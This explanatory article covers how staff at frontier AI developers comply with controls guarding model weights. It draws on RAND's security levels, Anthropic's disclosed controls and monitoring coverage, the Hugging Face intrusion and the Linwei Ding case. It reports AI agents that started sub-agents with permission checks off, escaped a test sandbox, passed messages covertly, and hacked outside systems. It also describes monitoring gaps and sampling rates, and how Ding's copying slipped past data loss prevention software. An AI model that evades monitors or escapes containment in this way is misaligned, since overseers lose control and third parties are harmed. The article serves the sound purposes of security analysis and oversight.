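# Insider compliance with security controls protecting frontier model weights

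## What model weights are and what the rules ask of staff

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, guard those models against theft with technical barriers and rules for staff. Insider compliance is the extent to which staff follow these rules, which require them to ask for access only when they need it, read a colleague's request before approving it, keep sensitive work on company machines, and look into warnings from monitoring software. An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, including contractors. Developers have only recently begun to describe their controls in public, and they disclose little about how staff behave under them. Much of what is known about insider compliance therefore comes from corporate security, laboratory work on alarms, and the guarding of nuclear weapons and material.

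The rules protect the model weights, a very large file of numbers. A neural network, the kind of program behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the billions of numbers in those calculations that training adjusts until the outputs are good. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer.

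Training a model costs far more than running it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that supplied much of the field's current vocabulary. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of a word). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Both models are long out of date, but the gap between training and running costs explains why a thief would target the weights. To use them, the thief would also need hardware, some skill, and the model's architecture, which RAND thought an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights.

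A thief only needs to copy the weights. The original keeps working as before, so the developer may not notice the theft, and it cannot recall the copy. The thief can also get around the developer's safeguards. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a developer can monitor its own online service for misuse but not a copy on someone else's servers, and that the thief can train the model to stop refusing requests.

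The large size of model weights helps the defender. A frontier model already filled terabytes in 2024. The know-how behind a model is far smaller and harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes techniques leaking through conversations, conference talks and visible screens, whereas a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers. Rules about weights can therefore focus on a few places and on the movement of very large files.

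Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of employees had access to the weights even at the developers that took security most seriously, and that in some sense they needed it. These employees were the people who build the models, the engineers who run the infrastructure, and the interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network. Nevo illustrated the risk with a calculation. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights and the chief executive is 98% sure of each one. If their choices are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is close to two in three. With 20 readers, it is still about one in three. To get the risk for 50 people below 5%, the executive would have to be 99.9% sure of every one of them.

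The 98% figure is illustrative, and the assumption of independence is doubtful because one recruiter or one shared grievance can influence several colleagues. Still, the calculation explains why security specialists care so much about how many people have access, even when they think well of each person.

### RAND's security levels

RAND based its 2024 framework on published attacks and on interviews with 32 experts. Eight of these were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and only two were specialists in insider threats. The framework lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Most of the categories are technical, such as running unauthorised code or compromising credentials. One, human intelligence, covers bribes, extortion, and candidates whom an adversary trains and then places in the company. Other categories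 can also involve staff. For example, an employee typing a password into a fake login page falls under compromised credentials.

The authors then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system at each level should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals who make opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups.
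- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged this level unattainable in 2024.

Each level has a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures the authors thought a system would need. RAND offered the benchmarks as a guide for security teams, not a certification standard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five levels but renamed them WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from a parallel scale for know-how.

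Some demands on staff begin at the lowest level, SL1, where employees get basic security training and may not share passwords. At SL2 they keep weights on servers and off laptops, log in with a physical security key, and are tested by the security team with fake phishing messages. The SL2 benchmark is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND counted them among the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 is the first level that addresses insiders, and four groups of its measures affect them.

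The first rule is to keep fewer copies of the weights. The company stores them in a small number of central locations, and researchers cannot simply make another copy. At SL2, the company may instead search its network for stray copies, since researchers may, as RAND noted, copy weights to a separate server to use them.

The SL3 benchmark also allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a channel with capped output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. All permissions expire and must be renewed. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect.

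The third group is hardened interfaces, which let people use the weights without being able to read them out. RAND described three kinds. In the first, staff can call only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. Even a function that returns a single weight would be unsafe, because someone could call it repeatedly until they had the whole model. In the second, staff can run any code they like on a server that tightly limits the rate of output (the section on nuclear custody calculates the effect of such limits). In the third, they can work without restriction in a room with no network connection, which no storage device may enter or leave. All three get in the way of ordinary research. According to RAND, popular debugging and interpretability software satisfied none of them, because it gives users full access to the weights. Researchers on a deadline therefore have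 an obvious reason to look for a way around rules that forbid their familiar tools.

Last, the benchmark includes an insider threat programme. The company runs background checks on all employees and, every six months, screens people with access to the weights more extensively. It tells staff that it monitors their interactions with the weights, partly as a deterrent, and trains them to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cited a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations, which found that in almost 40% of the cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

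At SL3, "Securing AI Model Weights" also recommends that software enforce security policies wherever feasible, so that the company need not rely on people to remember them. Its example is the millions of emails that people sent to addresses ending in .ml, the internet suffix of Mali, when they meant .mil, the suffix of the US military. Training cannot prevent every typing error in a workforce of that size, but a mail filter can stop the misaddressed emails.

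Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of authorised people to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They disagreed just as strongly about caps on output. When the report came out, RAND (2024) said in a press release that seven priority measures, including fewer copies of the weights, fewer authorised people, hardened interfaces and insider threat programmes, were feasible within a year and that none was yet widely used.

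### Anthropic's ten controls

Two years later, a developer's own list appeared. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, lists ten notable controls protecting the weights of its more capable Claude models. The company applies them under ASL-3, its name for a stronger tier of protection. The table shows what each control requires of staff.

| Control | How it works | What staff must do |
|---|---|---|
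| Egress bandwidth limits | The network caps the rate at which data can leave sensitive environments | Nothing, except that someone must notice a slow leak |
| Two-person control | A second employee must approve a request for access to weights | Judge the request and refuse a bad one |
| Software allowlisting | Employee devices run only pre-approved programs | Nothing from day to day; ask before using a new tool |
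| Hardware security keys | Login requires a physical token that works only on the genuine site | Carry the key and use it |
| Device authorisation | Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems that contain weights | Stay on the managed device |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Cloud policy blocks anyone from writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter | Nothing |
| Short privileged sessions | Privileged cloud logins expire after an hour | Log in again every hour |
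| Network segmentation | Barriers separate environments of different sensitivity | Nothing |
| Central security monitoring | Software pools the logs and flags anomalies | Read the alerts and act on them |
| Network source rules | Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials | Work from an approved network |

About half of the controls on the list work whether or not staff cooperate. The bandwidth cap, storage restrictions, segmentation, allowlist and network source rules constrain even employees who disagree with them or have never heard of them. These controls are close to what RAND meant by enforcement through code.

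These barriers still depend partly on people, who configure them and can grant exceptions. RAND wrote that it is critical that nobody can bypass two-person approval of code, whether through a "force submit" feature, by editing the files directly, or through an existing flaw. An administrator who switches off a barrier for one urgent job makes a compliance decision for everyone the barrier applies to.

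Hardware keys, managed devices and hourly logins all require the employee to do something, but the machine checks that it was done, and anyone who refuses cannot log in. Complying takes time and patience, and the greater risk is evasion rather than open refusal. An employee might leave a key permanently in an unattended laptop, for example, or move work to a system with looser rules. For compliance, the hardware key is the best designed of the three. It responds only to the genuine web domain, so the employee no longer has to spot fake login pages, which people do badly.

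Two-person control and central monitoring both depend on judgement. Two-person control works only if the second employee considers whether the request makes sense, and nearly every request will come from a colleague with legitimate work to do. If the approver clicks yes without reading, the system still records two approvals, and the log looks the same as it would after a careful review. For central monitoring, software can collect the logs and flag an odd transfer, but a person still has to decide whether to call someone about it.

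The bandwidth cap also depends on monitoring. Anthropic says it makes a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable", but the extra time helps only if someone detects and stops the transfer. So the controls that require the most of staff apply at the two points an insider would have to pass, the grant of access and the removal of data. Anthropic's list describes each control in a sentence or two, without figures on how often approvers refuse requests or how quickly staff respond to alerts. It therefore shows what the rules are but provides hardly any evidence of compliance. The August successor, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists model weight security among blocking interventions, alongside sandboxing and reviews of code changes.

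The limits of the standard matter as much as its contents. ASL-3 aims to stop most non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders". Anthropic puts three groups out of scope:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, for example through new kinds of attack or by compromising an insider;
- a small number of non-state groups, around ten, with state-level resources and the ability to develop new attacks;
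- sophisticated insiders, by which it means anyone inside the company who either has standing access to the systems that handle weights or is able to ask for temporary access to them.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. It covers a junior engineer who may request an afternoon on the relevant cluster, but not a skilled hacker in the sales department who has no way to get access to such systems. Nearly all of the hundreds of employees in Nevo's account would count as sophisticated insiders and so be excluded. Anthropic says it excludes these insiders because defending against them needs security investments beyond what it has achieved.

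ASL-3 therefore differs from RAND's SL3 despite the shared numeral. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, including disgruntled employees, while Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes the insiders best placed to do harm. Two-person control and monitoring still apply to those employees and presumably deter some of them, but Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop a determined one. Security against that group therefore depends a good deal on whether its members follow the rules willingly.

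### Four ways for the rules to fail

A security control is a technical barrier or a rule that prevents, records or reveals unauthorised access. Rule compliance means doing what such a rule requires, which is different from knowing the rule or agreeing with it. An employee who scores full marks in the annual training can still share a login. A control can fail in four ways when an insider is involved, and discussions of "the insider threat" often conflate them.

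*Theft* means deliberately taking weights while knowing that the company would forbid it. The motive may be money, a grievance, a cause, or fear for a relative. The employee may not feel that it is a betrayal, because, as RAND pointed out, a recruiter can hide who is asking and fit the story to the employee's beliefs. Someone who wants AI companies to be more open, or AI progress to be slower, may then think that handing over a file will help.

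*Carelessness* is a mistake by someone who does not realise that anything is wrong, such as putting a password in a shared document or choosing the wrong settings for a storage folder. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris about a USB cable, sold for $180, with hidden electronics that let an attacker remotely control the computer it is plugged into. When asked, Rodriguez said she would use a cable she found in a hallway and probably already had.

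In a *workaround*, an employee knowingly breaks a security rule to get work done, without intending harm, usually because the rule is slow to follow or blocks a tool. The standard case is a researcher who copies weights to private storage on the cluster because the approved server has a queue.

The remaining one is *failure to answer an alert*. An alert is a message from a monitoring system that something may be wrong. The system sends the message, but the person who receives it closes it, postpones it or never opens it. Approving an access request without thinking is much the same failure, since the request was the approver's chance to notice a problem. These failures often break no written rule.

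Of the four, only theft involves an enemy, and it is probably the rarest. RAND attributed a large portion of insider risk to people without malicious intent. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) collect several US government definitions and find that insider risk, as agencies commonly define it, covers harm that a person does "wittingly or unwittingly", including through carelessness and mistakes.

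The failures also make one another worse. When someone copies weights to an unofficial server as a workaround, the logging that would have recorded a theft doesn't cover that copy. When nobody answers an alert, a slow theft can finish. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that recruiters begin with favours that break a rule nobody takes seriously, and later threaten to expose the employee for those small breaches. Recruiting is easier in a workplace where everyone bends the rules a little. The failures still need different remedies. A faster approved server helps a researcher stuck in a queue but doesn't stop a thief, which is what screening and prosecution are for.

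### False alarms, missed threats and base rates

Whether people answer alerts depends heavily on how often the alerts are real. A false alarm is an alert with no real threat behind it, and a missed threat is a real threat that triggers no alert. The base rate is the share of monitored events that are real threats. For weights it must be very low, because nearly every access to them is for legitimate work.

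In an invented example, a company monitors 100,000 data transfers a year, of which 10 are attempted thefts, so the base rate is 1 in 10,000. Its monitoring software flags 90% of the thefts and only 1% of the harmless transfers. Over the year, it flags 9 thefts, misses 1, and raises about 1,000 false alarms (1% of 99,990). An analyst who opens an alert therefore has about a 0.9% chance (9 in 1,009) of finding a theft.

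In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of real threats that the system flags and *f* the share of harmless events that it flags, the chance that a given alert is real is

*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Ten thefts a year would already be alarming for one company. With one theft in the same 100,000 transfers, the chance that an alert is real drops to about 1 in 1,100, and an analyst who handles 20 alerts a week would wait about a year on average to see a real one. Cutting false alarms would improve these odds far more than catching every theft instead of 90%. If the software flagged 0.1% of harmless transfers instead of 1%, the analyst in the original example with ten thefts would find a theft in about one alert out of 12. The usual way to cut false alarms is to make the system less sensitive, which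 also makes it miss more threats.

An analyst who has closed several hundred false alarms in a row may reasonably expect the next one to be false too. Alarm response means acting when an alarm sounds, and the cry-wolf effect is the drop in alarm response after repeated false alarms. Experimenters who study alarms usually call alarm response "compliance", which can be confusing because someone can ignore an alarm without breaking any rule.

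### AI models as insiders

AI agents, models that carry out multi-step work on a computer by themselves, now have credentials inside a developer's network and write and run code there. Pistillo and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argue that organisations should treat such models as insider risks. They reduce the official definitions of insider risk to two elements: authorised access, and actions that cause damage, whether on purpose or not. An AI model with access to sensitive systems can meet both. Most insider programmes refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so a misbehaving model may fall outside them. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to test models adversarially in the setting where they will be used, monitor them continuously, and maintain controls that hold even if the tests and monitoring fail.

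Their memorandum is about government agencies that handle classified material. Much of its evidence of sabotage, deception and attempted self-copying comes from experiments designed to provoke such behaviour, and the authors accept that models need not act this way in ordinary use. Calling the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one also goes too far on compliance, because a model has no salary to lose and a prison sentence does not deter it. But the argument holds without the full analogy, since a model that makes an honest mistake with a valid credential does the same damage as a careless employee.

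Agents also add to the work of human insiders. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually needs its user's approval to run any command the user has not allowed in advance. Anthropic considers this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It says this is probably because the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious, so users are not very cautious. Most users have set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

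## What frontier AI developers have disclosed about their own staff

Direct evidence of how staff at AI developers behave under security rules comes from a handful of incidents, mostly in 2025 and 2026, and the companies disclosed most of these themselves. No one appears to have taken model weights in any of them. Many concern safeguards on AI agents, but protecting weights also depends on logs that somebody has to keep switched on and engineers who have to decide what an alert means.

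### Unlogged agents on a sensitive cluster

Anthropic described one case in its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) both discuss it. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a group of linked computers) with access to very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI, and its automated monitoring did not cover it. Following old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, so they could act without asking anyone. One of these agents deleted a large number of jobs (programs queued or running on the cluster).

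Anthropic found out about the agents because of the deletion. The company believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic now has blocking controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. When it published the report, its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all activity on clusters of this kind.

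It is hard to say which rule, if any, the employee broke. The case looks most like carelessness by several people. Someone wrote the instructions, someone left this employee out of the logging, and the employee then set an open-ended task.

Anthropic was lucky in one respect, because people notice when their jobs disappear. If the agent had instead copied weights to an unapproved server, nobody would have noticed anything missing, and Anthropic would have had no log of what the agent did.

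On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and was building controls to keep employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations". These controls, an example of the software enforcement that RAND recommends, address carelessness but would do less to stop an employee who wants the weaker mitigations and knows how to get them.

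### How much Anthropic monitors

Anthropic monitors its own agents mostly after they have acted, using one AI model to read records of what another has done and flag anything worrying. The coverage it reported in August, as quoted by Mowshowitz, applied to "most internal users". In the table, a scaffold is the software that lets a model act as an agent.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
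|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from the most common agent scaffolds | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Actions with possible real effects from the most common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

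The monitor that reads prompts also reads everything the output-only monitor flags, and in total it reads roughly half of all text from agent scaffolds. Both monitors check for deception, sabotage, attempts to weaken security, and attempts by an agent to hide from monitoring. They are meant to monitor the AI, but prompts often contain an employee's own words, so the prompt-reading monitor also reads some of what staff asked for.

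At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the monitor reads one item in 500. If an agent takes 100 suspicious steps and the sampling is independent, the monitor has about an 18% chance of reading at least one of them (1 − 0.998^100). Reaching a 50% chance would take about 350 steps, and the monitor would still have to recognise the problem. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at this rate.

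A second stage filters the flagged cases before anyone reads them. Mowshowitz reports that it cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of the categories Anthropic tested it also discards most of the true positives. In the earlier invented example, with 9 flagged thefts and about 1,000 false alarms, the filter would leave about 5 false alarms. If it also discarded 5 of the 9 thefts, nearly half of the remaining alerts would be thefts, which would help the analyst stay attentive. But no one would review 6 of the year's 10 thefts.

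Researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems review the cases that remain after filtering, about 50 a week, by hand and escalate those that need it. That load is manageable, which suggests that Anthropic designed the filter to fit the time its reviewers have. Anthropic discloses the number of cases but no measure of how carefully the researchers review them.

Anthropic also acknowledged that its setup offers "some simple ways to disable monitoring", but left the details out of the public version. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, which Mowshowitz points out is less comforting than it first sounds, because the known ones were worse.

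Anthropic discussed those weaknesses mainly as ones a misaligned model could exploit. If employees can exploit them too, the monitoring works only as long as staff choose to leave it on. A researcher who finds it a nuisance would be able to turn it off, and would at most be breaking a rule.

### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

The longest lapse that Anthropic disclosed involved its classifiers, AI filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The company first deployed models with these filters in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off from then until April 2026 for workers at human feedback vendors, outside firms whose staff rate and write conversations for use in training. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had roughly 133 million exchanges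 with unfiltered models.

The cause was a setting that marked the traffic as internal. It switched off both the filters and the log of what they would have flagged, so staff had no alerts to ignore during those eleven months. After learning of the problem, Anthropic used a newer model to check the conversations it had kept. Apart from deliberate safety testing, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. Anthropic also argued that real help with a weapon would take sustained exchanges over weeks.

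The same design error could affect controls on model weights. If an engineer exempts a server from a bandwidth cap for a legitimate transfer, and the exemption also stops the logging of transfers from that server, staff would have no reminder to end the exemption. Separating the switch for a control from the switch for its log takes little effort and gives someone a chance to notice that the exemption is still in place.

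Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report in the middle of the lapse. The report listed the filters among Anthropic's protections, along with manual vetting of users exempt from them, and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". In August, Anthropic raised the February rating to "low". There is no sign that anyone meant to mislead. Anthropic apparently believed in February that the filters covered everyone they were supposed to cover. A company can therefore misreport its own compliance in good faith, and an outside reader is even less likely to spot the error.

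Other lapses lasted because nobody checked for them. Anthropic found that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data had not worked for several generations of models, which it blamed partly on poor communication between teams. After the events at OpenAI described below, it also reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real systems. Based on this evidence, Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice a badly behaved model as quickly as it assumes.

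Anthropic's August report also described a deliberate breach. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from general release. The key worked for about two weeks before anyone told Anthropic, which then shut off the access within 90 minutes. The contractors reached no weights. When judging a security team, it is useful to separate the time taken to learn of a breach from the time taken to respond.

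### Warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes what its staff saw beforehand and what they did.

The first sign came in late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using a shared software service as a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using the same service to pass messages. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

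The agents kept going, and late on July 4 their activity brought the service down. Another alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found evidence that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials, and made further fixes by July 6. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on July 7.

New activity began a day later, and agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on July 19. It concluded the next day that the two were probably connected, told Hugging Face, and began to contain the agents.

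Staff investigated on June 27 and again on July 5 and found something real both times, which does not fit the cry-wolf effect. In June they also correctly identified the source. If they made an error, it was in judging how much the finding mattered, and that judgment may have seemed reasonable at the time. The test was meant to measure how well the models could hack, so tracing hacking-like behaviour to it gave responders an explanation that was innocent, at least on the surface.

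What staff learned also did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI wrote that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. An internal team had seen the board in late May, and responders had seen it on June 27. The responders treated the break-in as a flaw in one piece of software, fixed it, and let the evaluations resume.

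OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. That is fair, though hindsight also makes the signals look clearer than they were. The company listed the warnings that came before a serious incident. Judging the June decision would also require knowing how many similar findings its on-call staff handled that spring, and how many of those led to no incident.

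OpenAI's reforms include centralising and strengthening its incident response and improving its monitoring and alerting. It is separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing. AI models now sort almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person sees them, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. This sorting would not have settled what to do on June 27, when people already had the alert and knew where the activity came from. They needed a rule about when to stop a run and someone with the authority to apply it.

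OpenAI monitored other deployments more closely. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system, used across the company's standard internal deployments, in which a model reviews the sessions of staff's coding agents after they end and sends suspicious ones to human reviewers. The models in the July tests ran without the safeguards and automatic review that OpenAI applies to its products. Anthropic's lapses also happened where its monitoring coverage was thin. This is partly to be expected, because where monitoring is good, staff catch problems before they become incidents worth reporting.

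The new activity began on July 8, and OpenAI detected it eleven days later, on July 19. With detection that slow, a bandwidth cap would help protect model weights only if it made copying them take more than eleven days.

### Staff warnings at OpenAI

Reuters reported, in a story NDTV carried in November 2026, that some OpenAI employees began raising concerns about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

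Much of the complaint was about how widely OpenAI shared information. The company kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size may once have discouraged a thief, but an AI agent can now search it.

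In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after an outsider broke into the company's systems and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. When secret projects are discussed in channels like these, any employee can read about them without breaking a rule, so perfect compliance would not have helped much.

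Three people told Reuters that OpenAI employees often modified internal tools, including the isolated environments in which researchers test new models, and that the changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI had not regularly reviewed these tools either. This comes close to a workaround, because staff changed a security barrier to get their work done. The story does not say whether OpenAI required a check at the time, so it is unclear whether the changes broke a rule.

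OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security, including against insiders. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor its model weights. It now reviews its internal tools regularly, and one of Reuters' sources confirmed that it has restricted access to sensitive work. According to one source, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. The company was planning another "internal security sprint" when the story appeared. A month earlier, prosecutors had charged one of its engineers with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

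These accounts come from unnamed people, and employees whom management ignored are more likely to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones. The accounts also concern research know-how more than weights, and OpenAI disputes any suggestion that access to weights was broad. Still, five people described the same sharing of code, and the company did not deny having a large common repository.

The employees who gave these warnings wanted tighter rules, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a strict security team and careless staff. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, offered an explanation on X, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Employees who believe that about their managers have less reason to accept delays caused by security rules.

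### The dispute over Anthropic's standard

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an online forum, argues that Anthropic is probably in breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which explains how the company will assess and limit catastrophic risks. Anthropic runs its models on other companies' computers, so its weights can be no safer than those companies' security allows. According to the post, Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams at the companies that host its weights, but probably cannot.

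Anthropic puts "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, and its definition of them refers to access to "systems that process model weights". This could be read to cover data-centre managers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, who arguably have such access because they can get to the machines. In the discussion below the post, the critic argued that if these managers count as sophisticated insiders, the standard excludes powerful people at other companies, which few readers would guess, and that if they do not, Anthropic has to be able to stop them.

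An Anthropic employee took the second option. They had understood the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and did not know, even after asking around, why the policy was worded differently. They had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against people at partner companies who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights, but said that this was not their decision and that they did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security.

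That left a factual disagreement about what someone with physical access can do. Another reply cited Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed so that Amazon staff cannot read customers' data, and a review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps in that claim. The critic answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking it, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need to withstand them.

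The two sides were partly talking about different attacks. A system can stop an ordinary Amazon administrator from reading a customer's data and still fail against a team that takes the machine apart with an executive's approval. The NCC review also covers only one of the three cloud companies. The critic has the better case on the wording, because access to a system that processes weights is broader than authorised access to weights. It is unsettled whether Anthropic is in breach, because that depends on tests of its partners' hardware that outsiders cannot see.

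In the exchange, an Anthropic employee who discussed the policy in public and asked colleagues about it could not explain the definition of one of its central terms. Staff would need a clearer definition to comply with the policy when deciding whether a contractor or a partner's engineer may have access.

### Missing figures

Companies choose which of their failures to describe. Anthropic's August report left out events after July 15, apart from a few late additions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, could have asked for an external review but did not. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the transparency such reports add is welcome, but that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Mowshowitz, who was more generous, had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to admit to them. His reaction suggests that comparing companies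 by their disclosures can mislead, since a developer that looks hard for lapses and publishes them will seem worse than one that does neither.

The public versions also omit information readers need. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of its ten controls for model weights, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that readers cannot tell which six. The company withheld the weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search indexes and training data. This precaution is sensible, but it hides the parts of the system where staff behaviour may matter most.

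Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public does. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of the February report that included five passages unavailable to the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But it covered the risk from AI that automates research, not the protection of weights.

In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its test incidents, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had not fully said whether anyone inside or outside it had warned of the risk. This is among the most useful things to know for a study of compliance, because it would show whether nobody saw the danger or somebody disregarded a warning.

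None of these accounts gives a rate of compliance. Anthropic's figure of 50 manual reviews a week comes closest, but it was given without the number of cases that deserved a review. Calculating a rate would require counts such as how many requests for access to weights arrived in a year, how many the second approver refused, and how many employees with access worked outside the logs. Without the last count, readers can't tell how common cases like the employee on the sensitive cluster are at Anthropic.

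## Court cases and inquiries into insiders

Court cases reveal some of what companies don't publish, because lawyers can demand a company's logs and question its security staff under oath. The fullest public record of an insider at an AI developer comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who copied Google's confidential documents about AI chips and data centres. The record on Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors charged in October 2026, is shorter, and no trial has tested it. The useful questions about each case are which rule the insider broke, what the logs recorded, who else failed to follow a rule fully, and why nobody acted sooner.

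### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists the rules he accepted. He agreed to hold confidential information "in strict confidence", to use it only for Google's benefit, and to take no outside work that conflicted with the company's business. He signed the code of conduct on his second day. Google also trained all its staff to protect trade secrets, when they joined and periodically afterwards.

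Ding knew of at least some confidentiality rules. In August 2022, the chairman of a Chinese startup that had offered to make him chief technology officer asked him whether Google's internal library had confidentiality requirements. According to The Wire China, a news magazine that reported on the trial, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge no longer was once a person had left the job. By then he had uploaded nearly 600 documents to a personal account.

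Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them to his own Google Drive. Google ran data loss prevention software, which checks outgoing files for signs that they are confidential. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that the copying and pasting removed the signs this software relied on, such as identifiers of a document's author and the folder it came from. Courthouse News reported in *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* that, by the government's count, Ding moved 1,255 documents (about 14,000 pages) this way between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023.

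The logs nevertheless recorded the uploads. They also held other evidence, most of which The Wire China described from the trial:

- In August 2023, while applying to a Beijing startup incubator, Ding uploaded a demonstration video from his work computer to his personal account and let anyone with the link watch it. Three days later an executive at the incubator did. Prosecutors said the technology in the video was Google's.
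- During the same application, he downloaded a voice-changing program to his work laptop. Prosecutors said he had given the incubator a fake email address for a Google vice president and was preparing to take a call in that man's name.
- In December 2023 he used his laptop in China on days when someone was scanning his badge in California.

Google's security staff explained at trial why they had missed so much. One logging system captures about 3 trillion data points on employees' activity a day, and the software that tracks uploads and downloads records 6 million events a day. If each document counts as one event and the daily volume was similar at the time, Ding's uploads were about one in every 1.7 million events recorded while he was copying. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless transfer in 10,000 would have produced about 600 false alarms a day.

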